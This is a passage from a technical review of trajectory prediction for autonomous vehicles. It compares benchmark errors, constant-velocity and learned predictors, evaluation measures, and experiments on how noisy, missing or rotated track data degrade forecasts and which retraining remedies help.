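These errors are small partly because one of 25 predicted paths is usually close to the true one. At six seconds on the same dataset, SAIL's final error was 1.99 metres for the best of ten paths, 2.42 metres for the best of five and 6.45 metres for a single path. Some forecasts were also much worse than these averages. In SAIL's worst 1 per cent of cases, the best of five paths ended an average of 17.2 metres from the true position. The worst 5 per cent averaged 10.7 metres and accounted for more than a fifth of the total error.

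Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *SHARP*, forecast beyond six seconds by using the full 11 seconds of each Argoverse 2 recording. Their predictor, SHARP, needs only one second of history instead of the benchmark's usual five, which leaves up to 10 seconds to forecast. Each row of the table is for a forecast of the same moment, the end of the recording, from a different starting point. Prutsch and colleagues did not report the most likely path for the longest horizons.

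| Horizon | History | Final error, most likely path | Final error, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 8 s | 1.36 m | 0.48 m |
| 4 s | 7 s | 2.10 m | 0.70 m |
| 5 s | 6 s | 2.93 m | 0.94 m |
| 6 s | 5 s | 3.85 m | 1.20 m |
| 7 s | 4 s | | 1.48 m |
| 8 s | 3 s | | 1.76 m |
| 9 s | 2 s | | 2.06 m |
| 10 s | 1 s | | 2.48 m |

The longer forecasts also had less history, so the table overstates the effect of the horizon alone. A fairer comparison uses two forecasts that both start one second into the recording, with one second of history. Their best-of-six error was 1.16 metres at six seconds and 2.48 metres at ten. The error at ten seconds would have been 1.9 metres if it had grown in proportion to the horizon, and 3.2 metres if it had grown with the square of the horizon.

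The starting point matters almost as much. With one second of history, the six-second error was 1.16 metres for forecasts starting at the first second of the recording and 1.48 metres for those starting at the fifth, where the benchmark normally starts. This is probably because the dataset's makers looked for recordings that become difficult after that point. Yao found a similar pattern in Waymo's data, where road users departed further from constant velocity after 1.1 seconds, close to the benchmark's usual starting point, than after 5 seconds. Benchmark errors therefore describe moments chosen for their difficulty, and typical traffic should be easier to predict.

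Waymo's ranking averages results over three horizons, so the headline result of a recent leader such as DONUT-NLL does not show how its error grows with the horizon. *The WayHome* (Scheerer, Michalke and Mathes, 2023) lists the 2022 results separately for each horizon. The miss rate of that year's winner, MTRA, rose only from 10.1 per cent at three seconds to 11.5 per cent at five and 13.3 per cent at eight.

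That rise is gentle partly because Waymo allows larger errors at longer horizons. For a car travelling at 40 kilometres per hour or more, a forecast counts as a hit at three seconds if it is within 1 metre sideways and 2 metres along the road. At eight seconds the limits are 3 and 6 metres. A forecast that puts the car 5 metres too far ahead is a miss at three and five seconds but a hit at eight. These limits suit a planner that needs less precision about the distant future, but they make the miss rate a poor measure of how error grows.

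### Constant velocity against learned predictors

The advantage of learned predictors over simple ones appears at longer horizons. A 2022 evaluation by Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues compared three models on Waymo's data. The constant-velocity model used only the last observed state. An LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one step at a time, used the road user's past states. MotionCNN, which had come third in Waymo's 2021 challenge, also used the map and the surrounding road users. The table gives the final error for vehicles, in metres. The comparison favours MotionCNN because it could predict six paths and the others only one.

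| Model | 0.1 s | 1.1 s | 3.1 s | 5.1 s | 7.6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.034 | 0.84 | 5.7 | 14.1 | 27.3 |
| LSTM | 0.051 | 0.44 | 2.8 | 7.4 | 15.8 |
| MotionCNN | 0.038 | 0.42 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 10.1 |

At 0.1 seconds, the constant-velocity baseline beat both networks for vehicles, though only by millimetres. For pedestrians and cyclists, it beat the LSTM, and its error was within 7 millimetres of MotionCNN's. By 1.1 seconds, it was less accurate than the networks for all three types of road user. At 7.6 seconds, MotionCNN's error was 63 per cent lower than the baseline's for vehicles but only 12 per cent lower for pedestrians.

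The table covers only the road users that Waymo had selected for its challenge, about 7 per cent of all tracks. On the remaining tracks, MotionCNN did worse than constant velocity, with an average final error of 2.3 metres for vehicles against 1.8. The LSTM did best, with 1.1 metres. MotionCNN did worse than the LSTM because it had been trained only on the selected tracks, while the LSTM had been trained on all of them. Stationary road users make up about 53 per cent of all tracks but only 0.1 per cent of the selected ones. For vehicles that never moved, the best of MotionCNN's six paths ended an average of 1.9 metres from their true position.

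Both networks are old, so their errors are weak evidence of what current predictors can do. The training problem remains, however, because a predictor trained only on a benchmark's difficult cases can still fail on a parked car.

### Designs for long horizons

Some designs try to slow the growth of error by predicting the endpoint first. HOME, a predictor from 2021, divides an overhead view into small squares and estimates the probability that the road user will be in each one at the end of the forecast. It then picks several likely squares, keeping them a minimum distance apart so that they don't all represent the same future, and a second network draws a path to each. WayHome, the version by Scheerer and colleagues, makes separate probability grids for 3, 5 and 8 seconds. It picks six points from each grid but doesn't draw paths, so its points at different times may not fit together into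 one route.

WayHome had the lowest miss rate in the 2022 ranking at three seconds, 9.0 per cent, but at eight seconds its rate was 15.6 per cent, worse than MTRA's 13.3. One difficulty is that its grid is coarser at eight seconds. Each of the 256 by 256 squares must be a metre wide, three times as wide as at three seconds, to cover nearly all the positions that a vehicle might reach. Scheerer and colleagues also suspect that turns cause trouble, because their method spaces its points without knowing which way the vehicle will be facing at the end. The ranking compares complete systems, so it cannot isolate the value of choosing endpoints first, but it does show that this approach does not guarantee an advantage at long range.

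Other predictors refine a forecast in stages. At long horizons a path can exceed 100 metres, and the crossing or queue that will shape it may be far from the vehicle's current position. The model uses a rough first path to find the relevant parts of the scene. QCNet, a widely used predictor, proposes a set of paths and then corrects each one in a second pass. SmartRefine adds further passes, each of which re-examines the scene around the current path, and adjusts their number to the case. On the Argoverse 2 test set, it reduced QCNet's minFDE from 1.29 to 1.23 metres, about 5 per cent. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger, 2026) argues that gains of this size rarely justify the extra computing time.

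An alternative is to reuse earlier forecasts. A self-driving vehicle repeatedly forecasts the same road users' paths, so the endpoints from its last forecast can serve as a rough first guess for the next. SHARP builds on this idea by collecting information about lanes and road users near the old endpoints. It also passes its encoded description of the scene from one forecast to the next. When it combines the old description with the new, it gives more weight to matches between records of the same road user. Finally, it uses the old paths to adjust the new ones.

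Prutsch and colleagues added the parts one at a time to a version of the model that already carried some context forward. With five seconds of history, adding information from the old endpoints reduced the six-second minFDE from 1.28 to 1.22 metres, and matching each road user to its own record then reduced it to 1.19 metres. With only one second of history, the two parts together barely helped, and the error stayed near 2.55 metres. Training the model to forecast from each second of data twice, once with the carried context and once without it, reduced that error to 1.48 metres. With five seconds of history, the same change in training raised the error by 0.01 metres.

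The benefit of matching grew from 5 per cent with six seconds of observed history to 27 per cent with eight, although the forecast horizon also shrank from five seconds to three. To test whether reusing forecasts could carry mistakes forward, the researchers shifted the old endpoints at random by up to 5 metres along each axis. The error rose only from 1.19 to 1.23 metres, evidently because the new observations outweighed the faulty endpoints.

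Yao's model outputs the predicted path as a smooth polynomial curve, whereas most predictors output a list of separate positions. The network forecasts position, velocity and acceleration at three and six seconds ahead. Together with the current tracked position, these values determine a sixth-degree curve that starts exactly where the track ends and cannot jump between time steps. The model also represents past tracks and lanes as polynomials.

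On familiar data this brought no gain in accuracy. The better of two versions had a final error of 4.57 metres for its most likely path on Argoverse 2, against 4.31 for QCNet. For the best of six, the figures were 1.53 and 1.24 metres. (Yao's figure for QCNet is slightly lower than the 1.29 metres in the comparison with SmartRefine, which excludes results from combining several copies of a model.)

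The polynomial model's advantage appeared when Yao trained the models on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo's recordings, with the same length of history and the same kinds of map information in both datasets. The final error of QCNet's most likely path at 4.1 seconds rose from 2.30 metres on Argoverse 2 to 3.37 on Waymo. For the version of the polynomial model trained in the same way as QCNet, the error rose only from 2.83 to 2.94 metres. When the models were trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, QCNet's error rose from 2.18 to 4.21 metres and the polynomial model's from 2.16 to 3.61. Smooth curves therefore seem to make a predictor less dependent on the dataset it was trained on, though the size of the benefit varies a great deal. The test stopped at 4.1 seconds, so it does not show whether the benefit lasts to eight.

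Another approach combines a short-term model with a long-term one. Yalamanchi and colleagues, for example, blended a network's forecast with the lane's centre line, which improved accuracy at five and six seconds. The 2022 comparison suggests smaller gains at short horizons. Replacing MotionCNN with constant velocity for the first tenth of a second would have improved vehicle forecasts by 4 millimetres.

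The main alternative to specialized designs is to train larger models on more data. In Waymo's scaling study, Baniodeh and colleagues found that extra training compute is best used by growing the model about 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. A small model can also compete with a larger one by generating many possible futures and grouping similar ones together, up to the point where running the larger model takes less compute. Compute matters in a vehicle because the computer has to finish each forecast in a fraction of a second.

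### Choosing between a learned and a rule-based predictor

A learned predictor can do worse than a constant-velocity model on unfamiliar data. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system meant to detect these cases. It runs a learned predictor called MTR alongside the constant-velocity model. A second network, the router, scores both forecasts, and the system uses the one with the higher score.

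To train the router, the researchers compared the two models' forecasts with the true path in each training case and marked the one with the lower average error as better. They then trained the router to widen the gap between its scores for the better and the worse forecast. They did this while MTR was still learning, so that the training examples included MTR's poor early forecasts as well as its good later ones. A router trained only on a finished predictor's forecasts for familiar data would have few examples of failure to learn from.

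They then moved the system to a dataset that it had never seen. The table gives minADE in metres.

| Forecast | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse | Trained on Argoverse, tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| MTR alone | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity alone | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Router's choice | 3.05 | 4.41 |
| MTR trained on the test dataset | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The router did better than either model alone in both directions, and the result was similar when Li and colleagues replaced MTR with another predictor, Wayformer. A simpler rule, which ran three copies of MTR and switched to constant velocity when they disagreed too much, worked less well. On Argoverse its error was 4.19 metres, worse than using constant velocity every time. Disagreement between the copies was too noisy a sign of failure, and systems that rely on it to detect bad weather may have the same problem.

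The router's gain over MTR alone rose with the horizon, from 4.1 per cent at a tenth of a second to 57.3 per cent at eight seconds. Over a tenth of a second almost every path is nearly straight, so the two forecasts hardly differ and choosing between them makes little difference. By eight seconds they can be many metres apart. On familiar data the router did slightly worse than MTR alone, because it sometimes rejected a good forecast.

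Most of the gain came from the constant-velocity baseline rather than from the router's choices. On Argoverse, using constant velocity for every road user would have cut MTR's average error by 52 per cent, and the router cut it by 56 per cent. The paper cites the first Argoverse dataset, whose recordings last only five seconds in total, so it is unclear what data the eight-second figure is based on.

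MTR's error on Argoverse was suspiciously high, at nearly 17 times that of a copy trained there. When Yao moved QCNet from Argoverse 2 to Waymo with matched inputs, its single-path error rose by less than half, and in the other direction it nearly doubled. The models and horizons differ, but the contrast suggests that part of MTR's failure came from how the two datasets record tracks and maps, not just from differences in traffic. Falling back on constant velocity is a sensible precaution when a learned predictor breaks down, but the evidence does not show that it would help much when rain makes the predictor moderately worse.

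### What best-of-six scoring hides

On Argoverse 2, the best of SHARP's six predicted paths ended 1.20 metres from the true position at six seconds, while its most likely path ended 3.85 metres away. The gap between them grew from 0.88 metres at three seconds to 2.65 metres at six. Best-of-six scoring leaves out this error from choosing among the paths, which the planner cannot avoid and which grows faster in metres than the best path's error.

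Some papers add a penalty for low confidence. If the predictor gave the best path a probability $p$, the score becomes

$$\text{brier-minFDE}=\text{minFDE}+(1-p)^2 .$$

SHARP's score at six seconds was 1.82, so the average penalty was 0.62. Giving each of the six paths a probability of one sixth would produce a penalty of 0.69, so by this measure SHARP's confidences were only a little more informative than equal weights. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because two of the paths may end almost side by side, and then it matters little which got the higher probability. Still, the low minFDE comes much more from spreading the paths well than from predicting which one the driver would take.

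Which model ranks higher in unfamiliar conditions can depend on the measure. In Yao's comparison of models trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo, the polynomial model had a lower final error than QCNet for a single predicted path (2.94 metres against 3.37), but a higher one for a set of six (1.15 metres against 1.02).

Scoring only the most likely path would create another problem. At the junction where 70 per cent of drivers go straight, that path will be wrong three times in ten, so even a predictor with exactly the right probabilities will score poorly. Both minFDE and the single-path error are worth reporting, together with a score for the probabilities. A claim of robustness is weak if it rests on minFDE alone.

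### Whether a lower error means better driving

All these measures are open loop, meaning they compare a forecast with a recording in which nobody responds to what the self-driving car does. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Tran, Wu and colleagues connected a range of predictors to planners in a simulator where the surrounding traffic could react. They found that accuracy on a fixed dataset was a poor indicator of how well the car drove.

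"What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?" traces much of the mismatch between accuracy on a dataset and driving performance to the "dynamics gap". A forecast changes what the self-driving car does, which changes what other drivers do next. If a predictor wrongly expects an oncoming driver to yield, the car may pull out and force that driver to brake. The predictor must then make forecasts in a situation that its own error helped create and that isn't in the recorded data. Two predictors with the same error on a dataset can therefore lead the car into quite different traffic.

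Computing time was another cause, because the scene changes while the forecast is being computed. Prutsch and colleagues report that, for 64 road users on the same graphics processor, SHARP took 57 milliseconds and an earlier predictor, RealMotion, took 140. In the extra 83 milliseconds, two cars approaching each other, each at 10 metres per second, get 1.7 metres closer. By comparison, the two predictors' best-of-six errors on the standard Argoverse 2 test differ by 0.1 metres. A system can allow for a known delay by planning from a slightly later point in the forecast, but it still reacts later to anything unexpected.

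Later, in *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) combined leading predictors with several planners and found that higher open-loop accuracy did not always lead to better driving. Driving quality also depended on whether successive forecasts were consistent and whether the planner could use them well. Some much smaller versions of the predictors led to driving that was as good as with the originals, or better. Baniodeh and colleagues, however, found that closed-loop results improved along with open-loop ones as they scaled up their models.

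The two findings are compatible. Baniodeh and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from one family, which differ mainly in how well they have learned the task. Predictors of different designs also differ in speed, consistency and the kinds of mistake they make, and displacement error measures none of these. A difference of a few centimetres in minFDE between two designs is therefore little reason to expect the one with the lower error to make a car safer. A large rise in one predictor's error, with the same planner and traffic, is a better reason to expect worse driving, though only a closed-loop test can confirm it.

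## Experiments that damage the recorded tracks

The most direct way to measure how much bad input harms a predictor is to damage good input on purpose. Researchers first measure the predictor's error on clean recorded tracks. They then add noise to the same tracks, or delete observations, and measure the error again. The traffic and the true future paths stay the same, so any change in the error must come from the damage.

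This control is the method's strength, but the researchers choose the damage, and it may not resemble what rain or fog does to a track. The method also leaves out the effect of weather on behaviour, because the recorded drivers and pedestrians still move as they did on the day of recording. In deliberate attacks, such as those of Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), researchers instead search for the change that harms a forecast most.

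### A benchmark with three kinds of damage

An early systematic test came from Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*. They had met three faults when running predictors in a real vehicle, and they reproduced an extreme version of each in Waymo's data:

- They removed the map.
- They deleted everything except the latest observation of the road user, as if the vehicle had only just detected it.
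- They turned the road user's last recorded heading by 90 degrees.

The study compared a constant-velocity model, an LSTM, MotionCNN and MultiPath++. The last two also use the map and the surrounding road users. The test set held about 55,000 vehicles, 7,000 pedestrians and 1,800 cyclists. Each model predicted eight seconds ahead from one second of history. The table gives minADE in metres.

| Predictor | Clean | No map | One observation | Heading turned |
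|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 |
| LSTM | 5.16 | 5.16 | 9.44 | 23.45 |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 2.93 | 3.96 | 18.74 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.30 | 2.49 | 20.70 |

The wrong heading did by far the most harm because of a routine step in data preparation. Before each forecast, the software shifts and rotates the scene so that the road user sits at the origin and faces along a fixed axis. If the heading is wrong by 90 degrees, the map, the past track and the surrounding traffic all turn with it. The size of the error suggests that the networks followed the false heading. If a car covers 30 metres in eight seconds at a steady speed, a forecast that is correct except for being rotated by 90 degrees is wrong by 21 metres on average.

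Removing the history worsened MotionCNN's predictions more than MultiPath++'s because MotionCNN uses images that show positions but not speeds. With only one position, it could not directly infer how fast the road user was moving. MultiPath++ received the recorded speed along with the position.

That detail makes the late-detection test milder than a real late detection, because a tracker that infers speed from successive positions cannot do so from a single one. The constant-velocity model benefited in the same way. It was unaffected by all three kinds of damage because it always received the correct velocity, which a vehicle with a faulty heading or a one-point track might well not have.

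### Retraining on damaged copies

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues then trained new versions of the networks on the original data plus a damaged copy of it. They trained a separate version for each kind of damage and tested it on that kind. The table again gives minADE in metres.

| Predictor and damage | Damaged input, before | Damaged input, after | Clean input, before | Clean input, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
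| MotionCNN, no map | 2.93 | 1.59 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| MultiPath++, no map | 2.30 | 1.81 | 1.34 | 1.56 |
| LSTM, one observation | 9.44 | 9.37 | 5.16 | 5.17 |
| MotionCNN, one observation | 3.96 | 1.75 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| MultiPath++, one observation | 2.49 | 2.40 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| LSTM, heading turned | 23.45 | 6.30 | 5.16 | 5.39 |
| MotionCNN, heading turned | 18.74 | 1.46 | 1.39 | 1.45 |
| MultiPath++, heading turned | 20.70 | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.33 |

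Retraining almost eliminated the heading failure in MotionCNN and MultiPath++. But the offset was always exactly 90 degrees, so the networks had to handle only two versions of each scene, one correctly oriented and one rotated. They could distinguish them by whether the past track ran along the fixed axis or across it. An offset that varied from 5 to 40 degrees would be harder to recognise, but the benchmark did not include one.

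Removing the map raised the error of the original MultiPath++ by 72 per cent and that of the retrained version by 16 per cent, each relative to its own error on clean data. This comparison overstates the gain from retraining, because the retrained version was also worse on clean data. Its error without a map was 1.81 metres, still 35 per cent higher than the original version's 1.34 metres on clean data.

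Retraining gave the most uneven results for late detections. It cut MotionCNN's error by more than half, but MultiPath++ gained almost nothing, with a penalty of 86 per cent before retraining and 88 per cent after. The LSTM didn't improve either, because past observations were its only context. A lack of information can't explain the MultiPath++ result, since its single observation included speed, which MotionCNN lacked. The cause is more likely its design or training. Retraining on damaged tracks therefore doesn't reliably help, even with the type of damage it targets.

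### Forecasts that improved after damage

Average errors rose, but many individual forecasts improved. When Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues removed the map from predictors trained with one, a noticeable share of forecasts became more accurate. Deleting the history also improved many forecasts. After retraining, MotionCNN was more accurate without the map than with it for half of the road users. Both retrained map-based predictors were more accurate on tracks with the turned heading than on the original tracks more than half of the time.

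The researchers infer that the networks may not have learned the true relationships between the elements of a scene. If a predictor had learned how lanes relate to a car's future path, removing a lane should rarely improve its predictions.

Chance could more simply explain part of this. Any change in the input moves the predicted paths a little, and some will land closer to the recorded future by luck, especially when only the best path is scored. If a predictor has learned to cope with a kind of damage, the damaged and clean forecasts should each be more accurate about half of the time, so a result near one half is not evidence of faulty reasoning. Large improvements that recur in similar scenes would be better evidence, but the researchers left looking for them to future work.

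Improvements and failures partly cancel in an average, so a small average change in error can hide many large ones. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026), which adds random noise to nuScenes tracks, avoids this by averaging the absolute change in each case's minADE. This measures how unstable a predictor is, but it counts chance improvements as harm, so robustness results should also include the ordinary error.

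### Position noise and current predictors

Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, ran a similar experiment on five predictors newer than those in the 2023 benchmark, including QCNet and DeMo++, which is among the leading entries on Argoverse 2. They used the published versions, which were trained only on clean tracks.

The experiments add two kinds of noise to the recorded tracks. The first represents error in the vehicle's own sensors, including the effects of poor weather and light. Its standard deviation is 0.001 times the distance, or 0.1 metres at 100 metres. The second applies when a road user is hidden or too far away to sense, and the vehicle learns its position by radio from another vehicle (vehicle-to-everything communication, or V2X). This noise is much larger, up to 2 metres in the main test, because the sender may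 misjudge its own location. The table gives the results for DeMo++ at six seconds.

| Noise added | minADE, best of six | minFDE, best of six | Miss rate | Final error, most likely path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 m | 1.12 m | 12% | 3.70 m |
| Sensor noise only | 0.86 m | 1.39 m | 16% | 4.20 m |
| Sensor noise and 0.5 m radio noise | 1.33 m | 1.88 m | 23% | 5.50 m |
| Sensor noise and 1 m radio noise | 1.82 m | 2.52 m | 28% | 6.90 m |
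| Sensor noise and 2 m radio noise | 2.46 m | 3.40 m | 33% | 9.03 m |

The row with only sensor noise is the most relevant to weather. The noise raised DeMo++'s minADE by 41 per cent and its minFDE by 24 per cent, although Salehi and colleagues describe the predictors as relatively robust to it.

The position noise was probably not the main cause. At 40 metres its standard deviation is 0.04 metres, less than the roughly 0.085 metres of distance-dependent noise that Yao estimated Argoverse 2's supposedly clean vehicle tracks already contain at that range. But the experiment used the same number for heading, in radians, so for a car 50 metres away the added noise is 5 centimetres in position and almost 3 degrees in heading. A prediction that followed such a heading would be 3 metres off to the side after six seconds at 10 metres per second. Using one rule for position, velocity and heading,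 despite their different units, may therefore have affected the result more than the noise level did.

Under the heaviest noise, the error of the most sensitive predictor grew about sixfold. Even when the vehicle's own sensors had seen the road user for more than 90 per cent of the road user's history, 2 metres of radio noise in the remainder raised DeMo++'s minFDE by about 37 per cent. An earlier version of the study, *Mind the Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026), assumed a sensor range of 200 metres instead of 140. DeMo++'s minFDE under the heaviest noise was 3.29 metres in that version, so the assumed range made little difference.

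The researchers tested two remedies on DeMo++ and on Forecast-MAE, the most sensitive of the five predictors. In the first, they smoothed the track with a Kalman filter before the forecast. In the second, they retrained the predictor on noisy tracks, with radio noise drawn at random between 0.1 and 2 metres. When they raised the radio noise to 5 metres, far beyond the training range, minFDE with the filter was about 3.0 metres for DeMo++ and 9.8 metres for Forecast-MAE. With retraining, it was about 1.5 and 1.8 metres.

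Retraining clearly outperformed the filter, but the filter's settings assumed position noise of 0.3 metres throughout, far below the 5 metres in the hardest test. A filter given an estimate of the current noise level would perform better.

The noise may also have favoured retraining because each error was independent of the last, and a network can learn to average out independent errors. Real errors in a vehicle's satellite position usually persist for seconds.

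### NATRA

In *NATRA*, presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, Li, Li and colleagues put a denoising network in front of an existing predictor and trained the two together. They trained the denoiser without clean past tracks, using the true future track instead. They reasoned that real speed and direction help to predict where someone goes next, while random jitter does not.

Training combines four parts:

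1. The denoiser turns the noisy track $X$ into a cleaned track $\hat X$. Training rewards it for making $\hat X$ informative about the true future $Y$ and penalises it for keeping information about $X$. With $I$ for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and $\alpha$ for a chosen weight, the aim is to minimise
$$\alpha\, I(X;\hat X)-I(\hat X;Y).$$
Neither term can be calculated directly, so helper networks estimate an upper bound for the first and a lower bound for the second.
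2. This aim alone could distort the track beyond recognition. The training procedure therefore hides some positions and requires the denoiser to reconstruct them from the rest.
3. The predictor makes one set of forecasts from the cleaned track and another from the noisy one. Training improves the best path in each set.
4. A ranking penalty applies unless the forecast from the cleaned track is better by a set margin $\Delta$. If $d_{\text{clean}}$ and $d_{\text{noisy}}$ are the distances of the two best paths from the truth, the penalty is
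$$\max(0,\; d_{\text{clean}}-d_{\text{noisy}}+\Delta).$$

In use, the system needs only the denoiser and the predictor.

Most of the tests use people filmed from above rather than road users seen from a car. Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise of 0.2 or 0.4 metres to each position in ETH/UCY, a standard set of pedestrian recordings. They chose these values, 20 and 40 per cent of the distance a pedestrian walks in a second, to be challenging. The table gives the FDE in metres for the best of 20 predicted paths. Every method was trained on noisy tracks. GraphTern and EqMotion are existing predictors, and the wavelet filter is a standard way of removing rapid fluctuations from a signal.

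| Predictor | Noise | No denoising | Wavelet filter | NATRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphTern | 0.2 m | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| GraphTern | 0.4 m | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| EqMotion | 0.2 m | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| EqMotion | 0.4 m | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

NATRA cut the error by 17 to 21 per cent, but the simple wavelet filter achieved roughly half of that reduction or more. When the researchers added NATRA's parts one at a time to GraphTern at the higher noise level, the two mutual-information terms reduced FDE from 0.70 to 0.65 metres, only about a third of the total gain. Reconstructing hidden positions then reduced FDE to 0.59 metres, and the ranking penalty reduced it to 0.55.

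The benefit was smaller on driving data. For the HiVT predictor on the first Argoverse dataset, NATRA reduced minFDE from 1.48 to 1.37 metres, and the wavelet filter reduced it to 1.42. The noise setting was 4, but the paper's main text doesn't include a unit or a reason for that value. If the unit is metres, the setting is more than ten times the noise that Yao estimated in those tracks.

The researchers also tested natural noise. They fitted a smooth curve to each pedestrian's past track and kept the 10 per cent of tracks that deviated most from their curves. On this subset of ETH/UCY, NATRA reduced GraphTern's FDE from 0.66 to 0.54 metres. The test is useful because nobody designed the noise, but some of the selected tracks may be accurate records of people who swerved or stopped suddenly.

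### Short and broken histories

Bad weather can also remove observations. In *Recover to Predict*, Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a predictor trained on five seconds of history by giving it only the last second. The table gives QCNet's minFDE on Argoverse 2, in metres.

| Training | 1 s of history | 5 s of history |
|---|---|---|
| Full histories only | 1.526 | 1.253 |
| A separate model for each length | 1.293 | 1.253 |
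| CLLS, an earlier method for varying lengths | 1.247 | 1.215 |
| PRF, their method | 1.213 | 1.166 |

Losing four seconds of history raised the original model's error by 0.27 metres, but a model trained for short histories had only 0.04 metres of extra error. About 85 per cent of the added error therefore came from the mismatch between training and use, and the rest from the missing information. The figures for another predictor, DeMo, give nearly the same share. SHARP's large improvement with one second of history, after training on short histories, also suggests that the mismatch matters more than the missing information.

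This result applies to clean tracks. Noise would make the missing seconds more useful. The experiment did not combine short histories with noise, though the track of a car that has just emerged from spray may well be both short and noisy.

PRF works in stages. One module learns to make the network's internal description of a one-second history resemble its description of a two-second history. Further modules do the same from two seconds to three, and so on up to five. During training, another module must reconstruct the deleted positions, which forces the description to contain useful information about them. Going through the stages worked better than jumping directly from one second to five, with an error of 1.241 metres against 1.275 for DeMo. The extra stages slow the forecast, which took 0.14 seconds with a full history and 0.27 with the shortest, so the delay is longest for road users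 the vehicle has only just detected.

Other methods fill in the missing past explicitly. *RMP-YOLO* (2024), which took third place in Waymo's 2024 challenge, reconstructs incomplete tracks from the map and the surrounding road users before forecasting. *TaPD* (2026) fills in the early part of short tracks. *Improving Partially Observed Trajectories Forecasting by Target-driven Self-Distillation* (2025) instead trains one network to represent partial and complete tracks similarly. It covers both continuous gaps and observations missing at random.

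The way the software represents a gap in a track can affect the forecast more than the gap itself. In *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026) thinned Argoverse 2 histories from ten positions per second to five, two and one. Their predictor was a small LSTM without a map. The table gives its ADE in metres for a single six-second forecast.

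| Method | 10 per second | 5 per second | 2 per second | 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained for each rate | 3.11 | 3.21 | 3.43 | 3.75 |
| 10-per-second network, gaps filled along straight lines | 3.11 | 3.12 | 3.47 | 4.18 |
| 10-per-second network, last position repeated | 3.11 | 7.44 | 14.89 | 15.12 |
| 10-per-second network, gaps ignored | 3.11 | 17.26 | 34.02 | 38.19 |
| Constant velocity | 4.40 | 4.47 | 4.71 | 5.09 |

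Removing nine out of ten positions reduced the accuracy of a suitably trained network by about 20 per cent. When the software ignored the gaps, the error grew twelvefold, because the network processed one second of movement as a tenth of a second, which made the car appear ten times faster than it was. Filling the gaps with the last known position made a moving car appear to stand still and then jump. With either mistake, the network was much less accurate than a constant-velocity prediction.

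Filling gaps along straight lines added almost no error as long as at least two recorded positions per second remained. At one per second, it more than doubled the error for road users who stayed still, probably because it turned small jitters into what looked like slow, steady movement. The method also needs a position on each side of the gap, and the experiment always kept the newest position. When fog hides a car at the moment of the forecast, there is no later position to connect to, so the system has to extrapolate.

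Even the constant-velocity baseline's error depends on how it estimates speed. Gadzhiev and Morochko took the speed from the last two positions. Using the mean velocity over all five seconds raised the baseline's ADE for vehicles from 4.65 to 8.35 metres on their validation data. Averaging probably also explains part of the 7.75 metres that Argoverse 2's makers reported. On noisy tracks, however, the mean could give the lower error. With half a metre of independent noise in each position, a speed taken from two positions a tenth of a second apart has a standard error of about 7 metres per second. Any comparison with constant velocity on damaged tracks should therefore state how the baseline estimates speed.

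### Protection against other kinds of damage

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues warn that training on known faults can't guarantee robustness, because nobody can list every fault in advance. They tested each retrained network only on the damage it had trained on, so their experiment doesn't measure how well the training protects against other kinds. A direct test would be to train a predictor on each kind of damage and test it on all the others.

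The closest evidence comes from varying the amount of one kind of damage. Salehi and colleagues' retrained predictors handled 5 metres of radio noise after training on at most 2 metres. This is encouraging, but increasing noise of the same shape is a much smaller change than, for example, switching from noise to missing observations.

Li and colleagues call NATRA "noise-agnostic" and report gains with Gaussian noise, Poisson noise, a mixture of the two, and random scaling of the positions. In each case, however, the training data contained the same kind of noise as the test data. The design can therefore learn to handle several kinds of noise, but these experiments did not test whether a network trained on one kind can handle another.

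One way to cover more faults is to train on several together. In training *RealTraj*, a system for forecasting pedestrians' paths, Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma (2024) hid some detections and added noise to others. Their network takes unlinked detections as input instead of tracks, so it avoids the errors that occur when a tracker swaps two people's identities. Missed detections and position errors reduced its accuracy much less than that of the predictors they compared it with.

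### The cost on clean data

Hagenus and colleagues note that training on perturbed tracks often reduces accuracy on clean ones. The evidence from driving data is more mixed. In the 2023 benchmark, error on clean data changed by at most 4.5 per cent in either direction in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, MultiPath++ was trained partly without a map, and its error on clean data rose by 16 per cent.

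The small changes may be due to chance. Gadzhiev and Morochko trained ten copies of each of their networks from different random starting points, and the copies' errors had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 2.3 per cent. Differences of a few per cent between single versions of a network are therefore weak evidence of harm or benefit.

PRF improved accuracy on full histories, reducing QCNet's minFDE by 7 per cent. Much of that gain seems to come from extra training examples, which PRF can create by cutting several shorter ones from each recording. With DeMo, these examples reduced the error on full histories from 1.208 to 1.142 metres. Training on shortened tracks may do so little harm because a shortened track is still a true record of how someone moved, whereas noise and false headings add wrong information.

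For a vehicle that drives mostly in dry weather, even a small loss of accuracy on clean data affects most journeys. A system could avoid this loss by giving the predictor a reliable estimate of how noisy each track is, so that the predictor does not have to treat every track as possibly noisy.

### Matching the damage to real weather

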